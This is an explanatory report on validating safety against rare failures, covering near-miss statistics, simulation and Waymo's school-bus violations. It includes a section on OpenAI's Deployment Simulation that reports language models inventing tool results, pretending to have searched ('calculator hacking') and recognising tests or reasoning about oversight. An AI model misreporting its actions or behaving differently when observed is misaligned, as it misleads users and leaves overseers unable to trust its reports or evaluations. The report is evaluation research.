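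A death also makes the method much harder to use. The initial claim allows the car's death rate to be zero, and one death rules that out. In the worst case, all of the assessor's 90% confidence was in a rate at or very close to zero, so the claim no longer provides any support. The assessor then has to add another claim to continue, such as that no car could realistically have a death rate below some small figure.

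### Failures too rare to meet twice

Fixing the failures a developer finds may not make a car steadily safer, according to *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018) by Koopman, a vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University. He argues that much of the remaining danger may come from a huge number of unusual situations, each so rare that a fleet may never meet it twice. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed.

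Two hypothetical cars each fail once per million miles. The first has ten faults, each of which causes a failure every 10 million miles on average. The second has 10,000 faults, each of which causes one every 10 billion. Over 100 million miles, each car fails about 100 times, and engineers then fix every fault that caused a failure. They will almost certainly have found all ten of the first car's faults, but only about 100 of the second car's, so the second car's failure rate falls by 1%. Finding half of its faults would take about 7 billion miles of driving.

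The example shows that a long list of repairs is weak evidence of safety, but it doesn't show that real cars resemble the second car. One repair can cover many situations. If engineers train a car to slow down for any object it can't identify, it may handle a mattress, a sofa and a loose horse without having encountered any of them before. Waymo's low rate of serious crashes suggests that its cars handle many unfamiliar situations.

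Koopman also argues, according to Infobae, that overall safety statistics can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents. Crash counts leave out dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone, such as driving past stopped school buses, which led to a Waymo recall. Counting near misses as well as crashes gives engineers more data.

Engineers can estimate how many kinds of problem they have yet to see from how many they have seen only once. The method is called Good–Turing estimation, after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing:

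Chance that the next event is of a new type ≈ number of types seen exactly once / total number of events

Suppose a team has logged 500 anomalies, meaning any unexpected behaviour, and 40 of them are of types that appear only once. The chance that the next anomaly will be of a new type is about 40/500, or 8%. This estimate comes from treating each logged anomaly in turn as if it were the next one. For 40 of the 500, the other 499 include none of the same type, so that anomaly would have been new to the team.

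The estimate has a fairly wide margin of error. If another 20 types appear exactly twice, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 11%. If the fleet has one anomaly every 10,000 miles, the team should expect a new type about every 125,000 miles. For the two imaginary cars, the method would give almost 0% for the one with ten faults and about 99% for the one with 10,000, so the team could tell them apart long before anyone could measure a death rate.

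The amount of use needed depends on how the team defines a type of event. A mattress and a ladder in the road are one type if the team logs both as "object in road", but two if it labels them separately. The team should therefore fix its categories before counting and have two people label the same sample of events. Events also have to be independent, so 30 reports of one broken traffic light should count as one event.

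Good–Turing also gives a harmless hesitation the same weight as a near-fatal swerve. A team can apply it to serious anomalies alone, but if there are only 12 and three are one-offs, the estimate would be 25%, with a very wide margin of error. The estimate applies only to the conditions in the log, so a team that moves its cars to a snowy city should start a new log.

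## Learning about rare failures from near misses and replayed records

A team that can't drive billions of miles can try to learn more from the miles it has driven. It can count near misses, because they are far more common than crashes, or use replay, which runs a new version of the system on situations recorded in the field. Both methods replace some of the missing miles with assumptions. Counting near misses requires an assumption about how they relate to crashes, and replay requires one about how people in the recording would have reacted to a different system.

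### Time to collision

The usual measure of a near miss on the road is time to collision, the time left before two road users would hit each other if both kept their current speed and direction. If a car is 12 metres behind a van and closing at 6 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. Engineers record the lowest value in each encounter.

This simple version suits one car following another on a straight road. At junctions vehicles also approach from the side, so *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation* (Liu, Prato and Markkula, 2026) uses a two-dimensional version. It treats each vehicle as a rectangle, measures the gap between the rectangles along the direction of their relative movement, and divides that gap by their relative speed. If the vehicles are on course to miss each other, the time to collision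 is infinite.

Researchers do not agree on how low the value must be to count as a near miss. *Insights into vehicle conflicts based on traffic flow dynamics* reports thresholds from 0.5 to 6.0 seconds for rear-end conflicts at junctions with traffic lights. A car approaching a stationary queue at 50 km/h is 7 metres away at the lower threshold and 83 metres at the higher one, so counts from different studies are often not comparable. Very low values can be measurement errors. In *Learning from geometry-aware near misses to real-time COR* (2025), the researchers reviewed such cases by hand to check that the corners of two rectangles had not overlapped by mistake.

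### Extrapolating from near misses to collisions

A count of near misses doesn't give a collision rate, as *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) points out. To estimate one, researchers use extreme value theory, a branch of statistics that also helps engineers estimate the chance of a flood higher than any on record. They take every encounter below a chosen time to collision, fit a curve to how quickly the encounters become rarer towards zero, and extend the curve to zero, where the vehicles touch:

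Expected collisions = near misses × (1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here u is the threshold in seconds. The scale, σ, describes how quickly encounters become rarer just below the threshold, and a small value means that few get much closer. The shape, ξ, describes the far end of the curve. If ξ is negative, the curve stops σ/|ξ| seconds below the threshold, and anything beyond that point has zero probability under the model.

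Suppose a fleet has 200 encounters per million kilometres with a time to collision under one second, and the scale is 0.3.

| Shape (ξ) | Where the curve stops | Share of near misses expected to be collisions | Collisions per million km |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 3 seconds below the threshold | 1.7% | 3.5 |
| −0.2 | 1.5 seconds below | 0.4% | 0.8 |
| −0.3 | 1 second below, exactly at a collision | 0% | 0 |

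The same 200 near misses are therefore consistent with several collisions or none, and 200 events are too few to determine the shape. If the true shape is −0.2, the standard error of the estimate is about (1 − 0.2)/√200, or 0.057. The 95% range is about −0.31 to −0.09, which covers all three rows. A fit that overestimates the shape tends to underestimate the scale, which cancels part of the error, but the 95% range for the collision rate is still roughly 0.2 to 4 per million kilometres. A team that saw one collision in a million kilometres would have a range of about 0.03 to 5.6, so the near misses narrow the range less than one might expect from 200 events.

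The calculation also assumes that collisions happen in the same way as near misses. That is plausible when drivers brake a little too late behind the car in front. But a self-driving car that fails to recognise an overturned lorry may hit it at full speed without a series of near misses beforehand. More driving would narrow the estimate's statistical range without correcting this error.

*Vehicle-Level Safety Validation of AD/ADAS Systems via Extreme Value Analysis* (2026) applies extreme value analysis to Volvo field data. Its measure is the brake threat number, which compares the braking a car needs with the braking it can achieve. Åsljung and Fredriksson found in *Using Extreme Value Theory for Vehicle Level Safety Validation* that changing the measure significantly affected their conclusions.

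### Checks against recorded crashes

Some comparisons with real crashes are encouraging. *Validation of Collision Frequency Estimation Using Extreme Value Theory* (Åsljung, Nilsson and Fredriksson) used a field test of 250,000 kilometres and got reasonable estimates compared with crash statistics. It checked only rear-end collisions, which probably suit the method best. *A bi-level framework for real-time crash risk forecasting* describes a study of freeway lane changes in which the estimates differed from observed crashes by a relatively large amount. In *Real-time risk estimation for active road safety* (2024), a model built on Waymo sensor data gave reasonably precise estimates, but some severe near misses fell outside its confidence intervals. If a model has trouble with severe near misses, its estimates for collisions deserve more caution.

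Liu and colleagues tested whether simulated near misses could predict crashes at five junctions in Leeds, England. They simulated a weekday rush hour five times at each junction, with traffic from a machine learning model trained on human driving. When they estimated crashes separately from each run and averaged the five estimates, the average fell within the 95% confidence interval of the police record at all five junctions. When they pooled the near misses from all five runs to make one estimate, it fell within the interval at only three. At one junction that averaged one recorded crash a year, averaging the estimates gave a prediction of 1.79 crashes, and pooling the near misses gave 0.01.

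Even a score of five out of five is fairly easy to get. Three years of police records gave that junction an interval of 0.21 to 2.92 crashes a year, so an estimate could be nearly three times too high and still count as correct. Liu and colleagues also extrapolated from rush-hour traffic to every hour of the year, which should make the estimates too high. Some of the agreement may therefore come from errors that cancel out.

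Near misses are more reliable as a warning. If encounters under one second rise from 200 to 300 per million kilometres on the same roads after a software update, the team should investigate, even though it can't say how many collisions to expect. Åsljung's *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles* proposes this kind of monitoring after release. In a hypothetical development project, it considerably reduced people's exposure to an unsafe function compared with waiting for collisions.

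### Why safety-driver interventions are a poor measure

California's disengagement reports might be used as a count of near misses. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) cite a rate of about one disengagement per 50,000 miles for the best self-driving cars in 2021, compared with one crash per 530,000 miles for human drivers. They conclude that the cars were much less safe than people, but note that critics consider disengagement rates biased.

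The conclusion doesn't follow, because a disengagement isn't a crash. If one in ten disengagements prevented a crash, then without their supervisors the cars would have crashed about as often as human drivers do. If one in 100 did, the cars would have crashed about a tenth as often as human drivers.

A company could reduce its count of driver takeovers by testing on quiet roads, or by telling drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make the tests more dangerous. The count also leaves out any error the driver didn't notice. Engineers can learn more by examining and replaying recordings of takeovers than by counting them.

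### Rebuilding and varying a recorded situation

To replay a takeover, engineers use the sensor log to work out the position, size and speed of every road user, often at intervals of a tenth of a second. They place the road users on a map in a simulator and first run the software version that was driving at the time. If the simulated car behaves differently from the real one, the reconstruction is missing something, such as glare from a low sun. Once the old version's behaviour matches the log, they run the new version.

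A single replay shows only how the new version handles one situation, so engineers vary the details. They might make a van pull out half a second earlier, or make the road wet. Varying five such features, with ten values each, gives 100,000 combinations. Most will be uneventful. Some will hardly ever occur on a real road, so the share of combinations that end in a crash does not estimate how often the system would crash in real driving.

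Weighted sampling, which statisticians call importance sampling, can turn these results into a rate. Engineers simulate dangerous situations more often than they occur in traffic, then give each crash less weight to compensate:

Estimated crash rate = (1/n) × the sum of P/q over all runs that end in a crash

Here n is the number of runs, P is the probability of the simulated situation in real traffic, and q is its probability in the simulation. Suppose another car cuts in sharply in one of every 10,000 encounters, and engineers raise this to one in two in the simulation. Each crash after a sharp cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 1,000 runs include 50 such crashes and no others, the estimated rate is 50 × 0.0002/1,000, or one crash per 100,000 encounters. With ordinary sampling, the engineers would expect only one crash in 100,000 runs.

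The method works badly if the engineers are wrong about which situations are dangerous. In this example, a crash in an encounter without a sharp cut-in has a weight of about 2. One such crash would raise the estimated rate about 200-fold, and a study of 1,000 runs might easily miss it.

### Feng and colleagues' simulated traffic

Real traffic has too many possible situations for engineers to set the probabilities by hand. Feng and colleagues, writing in *Nature*, used reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards, to train a neural network to choose when a nearby car should make a dangerous manoeuvre. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because almost every moment of driving is uneventful, so the researchers removed those moments, more than 99% of the total, and trained the network on the rest. The other simulated cars drove normally.

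In a simulated 400-metre drive on a two-lane highway, the method needed about 91,000 tests to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, while ordinary simulated traffic would have needed 190 million. The car crashed about once in 310 of the method's tests, compared with once in 6.3 million in ordinary simulated traffic, and the weights corrected the estimate for this difference.

Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks while a computer surrounded it with virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each. However, the car's sensors never had to detect another physical car during these tests.

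The researchers call their estimates unbiased, meaning that on average they match the results from ordinary simulated traffic. The estimates could still be wrong about real roads. For example, if the traffic model contains no drivers who run red lights, weighting the results cannot account for them. The study also focused on other vehicles and road layout, and left weather for later work.

*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) gives a learning program more frequent guidance about safety by using risk fields, which describe how dangerous different positions around a car are.

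Liu and colleagues' results show that simulated crashes can still be very unreliable. Their machine learning model produced fairly realistic near misses, but its simulated crashes at one junction equated to 47,304 a year, compared with an actual rate of 2.67. At another junction, the annual figure of 1,752 extrapolates from a single crash in the five simulated hours. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few real crashes for the model to learn how they happen.

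### When a recording stops being valid

In the simplest kind of replay, other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the new system does. Suppose the recorded car was travelling at 54 km/h with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed. The new software brakes at 3 metres per second squared for a ball in the road that the old software ignored. The car behind keeps to its recorded speed and hits the first car after about 3.7 seconds. A real driver would probably have braked, so the replay has produced a false crash.

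Replay can also hide crashes. If a cyclist stopped because the old version signalled a turn, the recorded cyclist will stop again even if the new version fails to signal. Engineers can replace the recorded road users with simulated ones that react, but the result then depends on how realistic those reactions are. Reporting how long the new version stayed close to the recorded path also helps, because the evidence gets weaker once it leaves that path.

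Recorded conversations have the same problem. If a new chatbot gives a different answer, the user's recorded reply may no longer make sense.

### How Deployment Simulation works

OpenAI's Deployment Simulation limits this problem by replaying only one answer at a time. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They choose a random user message from a past conversation, delete everything after it, and have the new model write the next answer. The method can't show how users would respond to that answer, although early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

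A separate language model checks each answer for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing hateful content, inventing tool results, or claiming to be working on a task in the background. The share of answers with each problem is the forecast of how often the new model will show it. After release, the researchers measure the rates in real conversations the same way.

They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The sample left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving its models, so the results may not apply to them.

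The researchers registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team examined the outcomes. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Deployment Simulation correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common in 12 of the 13 cases (92%) where its rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's standard test, which uses real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, was right in 7 of the 13 (54%). These cases cover only disallowed content, because the standard test doesn't measure other kinds of misbehaviour. With smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the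 standard test in 16.

Three of the standard test's six errors concerned extremist content. The test recorded no failures on this content for any of the models, so it could not predict a change in either direction. A large sample of ordinary conversations can reveal differences between models that all pass a small set of difficult prompts.

For GPT-5.4, the researchers also compared their forecasts with the simpler guess that each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Deployment Simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only 3 of the other 9. Overall, it was not significantly better than the simpler guess. A developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change, so it can't use the simulation only where it works best.

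The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). If the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had done a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a more accurate forecast.

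To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations. Any difference from its real behaviour then had to come from the simulation rather than from a change in what users asked. Most of the largest errors came from the simulation. Without that source of error, the worst remaining forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5.

Tools are especially hard to simulate for software agents, which may read files and send requests hundreds of times in one task. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. The researchers therefore used another language model to imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. When a model was asked to pick the real session from a pair of real and simulated ones, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time.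 This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing, after the researchers gave the imitating model the original session, the code and examples of past responses. The original session is less helpful when the new model takes a very different approach, and a recorded car journey has the same limitation.

### Models that recognise tests

A language model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with real users. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2, using real conversations, simulated ones and several existing tests of coding, mathematics and misbehaviour.

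| Measure | Real conversations | Deployment Simulation | Existing tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, when asked, classifies the conversation as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9% to 100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions that its alignment is being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 0% to 26.8% |
| The model's reasoning considers how it is being overseen | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The model could identify the existing tests largely from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". But a model that recognises a test when asked may not think about it while answering. GPT-5.2 classified every attempt at one coding test as a test, yet its reasoning during those attempts never mentioned an alignment test. The highest figure in the second row comes from tests of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers do not want, so scores on those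 tests are harder to trust as a guide to ordinary use.

Test recognition probably doesn't explain why Deployment Simulation predicted the direction of change better than the standard test did. That test also used prompts from real conversations, and it was not among the tests in the table.

### The rarest behaviour it can measure

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The 3/n bound therefore still applies to replay, although replay lets a developer collect the sample before release. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is the same idea as weighted sampling for cars. This would not help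 with a failure that arises only from a new ability that no past user could have tried.

The researchers also looked for misbehaviour outside their 20 categories. In retrospect, they searched simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found calculator hacking, which was new with that model, so the method could have warned OpenAI before release. For GPT-5.4, they found no new type in about 700,000 real conversations. They conclude that any new type probably occurred less than once in 35,000 answers. This assumes that their automated search would notice anything that appeared at least ten times, and one past success is limited evidence that it would.

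### A developer testing its own method

OpenAI built the models, the simulation and the graders, and it holds the private conversations needed to check the results. Registering the forecasts made it harder for the team to adjust them to fit the outcomes. The team also reported corrections that made its method look less impressive, including one to a mistyped figure that had favoured the method.

Registration doesn't protect against errors in the grading, though. The same graders scored the simulated and the real conversations, so a mistake they made in both could go unnoticed. If they missed half the lies in each set, a forecast could match the measured rate perfectly while both rates were half the true one.

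Outside researchers can try the method on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of these conversations, and their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, while guessing would be right in 50%. An independent group could therefore make rough forecasts for OpenAI's models, but it would need OpenAI's records to check them.

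## Turning field findings into new tests, requirements and safety cases

When a developer learns that its system has failed in the field, it has to find the cause, change the system or limit its use, and then check the change on real cases. Waymo's trouble with school buses shows most of these steps, and US safety agencies have published many of the documents about it. Drivers in the US generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out. During the 2025–26 school year, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past such buses, sometimes while children were getting on or off.

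The table shows the steps for handling a finding, from the first report to the final check. It includes a regression test, which engineers rerun on every new version to make sure an old fault has not come back.

| Step | What the team should produce | How the finding can get lost |
|---|---|---|
| Report | A dated record with the place and software version | Witnesses don't know whom to tell |
| Triage | A decision about how urgent the problem is | Staff set it aside because nobody was hurt |
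| Cause | An explanation that engineers can test | The team stops at the first plausible cause |
| Reproduction | A laboratory test that the faulty version fails | The simulator lacks the detail that set off the failure |
| Hazard analysis | A revised list of what could go wrong and how badly | The team adds this event but not similar ones |
| Requirement or operating conditions | A rule specific enough to test, or a limit on use | Engineers change the software without writing down the rule |
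| Fix | A new version, and a record of which units have it | Some units keep running the old version |
| Regression test | A permanent test for all later versions | Someone removes a test that delays releases |
| Field check | Failures and encounters counted since the fix | The team stops counting after the release |

### How the failures came to light

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo taxi with no safety driver came out of a side street next to a stopped school bus. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near children getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm. The US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation on 17 October. *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (NHTSA, 2025) cites a media report as the reason for the investigation and lists no complaints, crashes or manufacturer's field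 reports. NHTSA still thought it very likely that similar incidents had happened before, because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week.

Waymo had also found a problem through its own monitoring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted that December, also dates the first known event to 22 September. A car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. The report does not name the city, so this may or may not be the Atlanta incident.

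The most systematic reports came from Austin, Texas, where school buses have cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. According to KSL's *Probe reports Waymo self-driving cars illegally passed school buses 19 times*, the school district wrote on 20 November that Waymo's cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. A city without such cameras might have had as many violations and detected hardly any of them.

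Waymo reported no collisions in these events, so the crash reports that NHTSA requires would not have revealed them.

### Finding and reproducing the cause

In October, Waymo's engineers investigated why its cars were passing stopped school buses more often. They traced the behaviour to software that Waymo released on 20 August and deployed widely in mid-September. The cars already had a feature to keep them from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the cars predicted other road users' actions. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on to clear the road.

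A good explanation of a fault also predicts when the fault should be absent. If Waymo's explanation is complete, the behaviour should not appear in versions before the 20 August 2025 release. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. The total does not show when each one happened, but any violation before the release would need another explanation.

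To reproduce the fault, engineers can replay a recorded encounter with both versions of the software. If the replay reproduces it, the August version should drive off and the earlier one should stay where it is. The tests also need situations where the car should move, such as when a bus has switched off its red lights and is trying to pull out. Without them, engineers might fix the violations in a way that makes the car block buses.

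A simulator also has to show the bus's signals realistically. In Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, a Waymo spokesperson describes working with the school district to collect data on its buses' light patterns in various conditions. Waymo's recall report mentions "successful validation" of the fix but doesn't describe the tests.

An investigation like this needs detailed data. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for the exact software version in each incident, the cause of the incident, and how the company had learned of it. It wanted video from at least 30 seconds before each violation to 30 seconds after it, including any help from a remote assistant, a person who advises the car from elsewhere. It also asked for each vehicle's exposure, meaning the number of times it had encountered a stopped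 school bus.

### Changing the software or the operating conditions

Waymo decided on 30 October to send out the fix without waiting for its next regular release, and installed it on all affected cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. Under the new rule, staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing or its stop arm out takes priority over making way for another vehicle. That rule is specific enough for a regression test. A thorough hazard analysis would also look for other situations where making way could override a traffic law, such as when an ambulance comes up behind a car at a red light.

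On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had a fix and planned a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). On 2 December, Waymo's Safety Board decided to issue a recall, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. Waymo owned all of the vehicles and had already updated them, so the recall did not require taking them off the road.

A developer can also reduce the danger by changing the operating conditions, often much sooner than it can write and test new software. After an empty Waymo taxi drove into a flooded section of road on 20 April 2026, the company tightened its restrictions for bad weather and changed its maps the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026).

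Austin's school district had asked Waymo for a similar limit, under which its cars would not operate while children travelled to and from school. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes the district saying that Waymo refused. Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told CBS he was confident that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers, who had committed more than 10,000 violations a year in Austin.

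That comparison also needs the number of encounters. Waymo had about 24 violations in the first five months of the school year, and human drivers would have had about 5,000 in that time at the rate Peña gave. Waymo's rate per encounter was lower only if its cars met a stopped bus more than about once for every 200 times human drivers did. This may be true, but Waymo has not published the figures. Even if it is, a pause during school hours would have protected children while the company looked for the fault, though Waymo would have provided fewer rides.

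### Violations after the fix

In its November letter, the Austin district counted five incidents after Waymo said it had updated the software. But Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November, so some of the cars involved may not have had it yet. Waymo knows of 12 citations that it attributes to the original fault, the last on 14 November.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident on 12 January 2026 that late installation can't explain. An empty Waymo stopped for a bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus.

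The November fix changed how the car weighs one reason for moving against another, so it might not help when a person gives the car false information. Engineers could not find this failure in a simulation whose remote assistant is always right. They would have to decide what the car should do when the assistant's answer conflicts with what the car's cameras show, and then test that behavior. One option is to make the car wait for a second assistant to confirm the answer.

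School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* reports 24 violations in Austin by mid-January, five more than in the November letter. The first 19 came in about 13 weeks, or 1.5 a week. If holidays left about five school weeks in the later period, the old rate would have produced about seven violations. Five or fewer would occur by chance about a quarter of the time, so Austin's count is too small to show whether the fix helped.

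On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new investigation of 2,895 vehicles to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that the total is hidden in the public filing.

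The fix clearly did not end the violations, but it may have reduced them. If there were 20 incidents in the nine school weeks before the fix and 25 in the 30 school weeks after it, most would have come after the fix even though the weekly rate had fallen by 62%. Growth in the fleet would raise the later count further.

Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but a citation depends on someone recording the violation and the police acting on it, and Waymo's first known event did not lead to a citation. The period also includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses are on the road. The NTSB's investigation was still open when it published its preliminary report in March.

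### How ISO 21448 treats unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers dangers that arise without anything breaking, as with the cars that drove on because their software classified them as being in the way. It applies when a system works as intended but its design is inadequate for a particular situation, or when people misuse it in a foreseeable way. The standard classifies situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them.

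| | Known to the developer | Unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not hazardous | The car waits correctly for an ordinary school bus | The car correctly handles a type of bus that nobody tested |
| Hazardous | The car drives on early, after engineers have identified the fault | The same behaviour before anyone has noticed it |

For a known hazard, developers work out which circumstances set off the unsafe behaviour, called the triggering conditions. They change the design or restrict the system's use, then test the result. They can't write a test for a hazard they haven't thought of, so they have to search for it. They can vary simulated situations at random, drive in a wide range of real conditions, and study unexpected behaviour in field records.

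The developer sets an acceptable level of risk and works out how much real or simulated driving would support a claim to have met it. The distance needed can be enormous when failures are rare. Following the standard also doesn't reveal how many unknown hazards remain, though counting the types of anomaly seen only once can give a rough idea.

ISO 21448 also calls for monitoring after release. An update can create new unknown hazards, so their number may not fall steadily even as engineers find and fix them. Waymo's August release appears to have done this by changing a prediction method that other parts of the software relied on.

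### Field indicators in UL 4600

Engineers also need to know which of their safety arguments a field failure undermines. Under UL 4600, a US standard for autonomous products first published in 2020, the developer writes a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The developer links claims in that argument to safety performance indicators, which are measurements with limits set in advance. If a measurement exceeds its limit, the developer has to treat the linked claim as doubtful, even if nobody has been hurt.

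A safety case for school buses might use the following illustrative claims and indicators, which do not come from Waymo's safety case.

| Claim | Field indicator |
|---|---|
| The car recognises stopped school buses and their signals | Share of stopped buses it missed in a random sample of recordings |
| It waits until the signals are off | Early departures per 10,000 encounters |
| Remote assistants answer its questions correctly | Wrong answers per 1,000 questions about buses |
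| The company learns of every violation | Share of violations on bus cameras that its own monitoring missed |

A team that kept only a total count of violations might have mistaken the January incident for a failure of the November fix. With separate indicators, the incident would count as evidence against the claim about remote assistants. Even rare mistakes by assistants can matter. If a car asks for help in one of every 50 encounters and the assistant wrongly tells it to go in one of every 100 answers, the assistant's mistakes alone cause one violation per 5,000 encounters.

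Suppose the safety case claims no more than one violation per 10,000 encounters, and the fleet has three in 5,000. At the claimed rate, the expected number is 0.5. If the violations are independent, the chance of three or more is:

1 − e^(−0.5) × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5²/2) ≈ 0.014

Three or more violations would therefore occur only about 1.4% of the time if the true rate were exactly at the limit, and less often if it were lower. The observed rate is six per 10,000, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2 to 17.5. The team should check that all three were violations and did not share a single unusual cause, such as one badly placed bus stop. Unless this check changes the result, the team can no longer rely on the claim.

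The team could set an alarm to go off at three violations in each block of 5,000 encounters.

| True violations per 10,000 encounters | Chance of an alarm in one block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 6 | 58% |
| 10 | 88% |

The alarm would usually miss a rate twice as high as the claim allows. Over 20 blocks, it would also have about a 25% chance of going off at least once even if the claim were true. A lower threshold would catch problems sooner but cause more false alarms. The team can also keep a running total across blocks, because a modest increase becomes clearer as encounters accumulate.

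After a fix, the team needs new evidence for the claim. By the 3/n rule, about 30,000 encounters without a violation would support a violation rate of at most one in 10,000. According to Peña, Waymo's vehicles encounter school buses thousands of times a week. At 3,000 a week, the check would take ten weeks. If monitoring detected only half of the violations, the fleet would need 60,000 encounters with none detected, which would take 20 weeks.

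UL 4600 leaves the limits to the developer, which makes sense for a standard that covers many kinds of machine. But a developer could choose limits that its system will easily meet, so an independent assessor has to question the limits as well as the measurements.

### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

Regulators have begun to require this kind of argument. On 24 June 2026, the vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two sets of rules for fully automated driving, Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185. According to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, the two sets have the same technical requirements but belong to international agreements with different members.

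UN Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, under which one member country's approval of a vehicle type also counts in the others, so manufacturers can sell it there without further checks. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to the 1998 agreement, which includes the US, Canada and China but has no such mutual recognition. In the US, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, so the rules would not by themselves require government approval before sale.

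Before approval, a manufacturer has to provide several kinds of evidence:

- **Safety management.** Auditors examine how the company finds, reports and corrects safety problems throughout the system's life.
- **A safety case.** The company has to argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.
- **Simulation.** Virtual tests must meet credibility criteria. A June amendment described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would make manufacturers document what each set of simulation tools covers and where its limits lie.
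- **Track tests and real-world trials.** These have to show that the design is sound and that the car obeys traffic rules.

So the rules require field evidence before approval. But Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft used a safety case instead of a single performance threshold. The amount of road testing a manufacturer needs therefore seems to depend on what its safety case claims and what the assessor accepts. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), UNECE says the vehicles must drive at least as well as a competent human driver. The choice of human baseline is therefore open to argument, as it is for Waymo's crash rates.

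After approval, the manufacturer must continuously monitor how its vehicles perform and report the results. Each vehicle must also store safety-relevant data that authorities can examine. These duties matter most for a fault like Waymo's, which an update introduced into cars already in service.

The details are still being worked out. A May 2026 list of future work, published by GlobalAutoRegs, includes how in-service monitoring will work in practice and which system updates need regulators' attention. The FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, welcomed the rules but warned in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* against treating them as "the definitive validation" of the technology.

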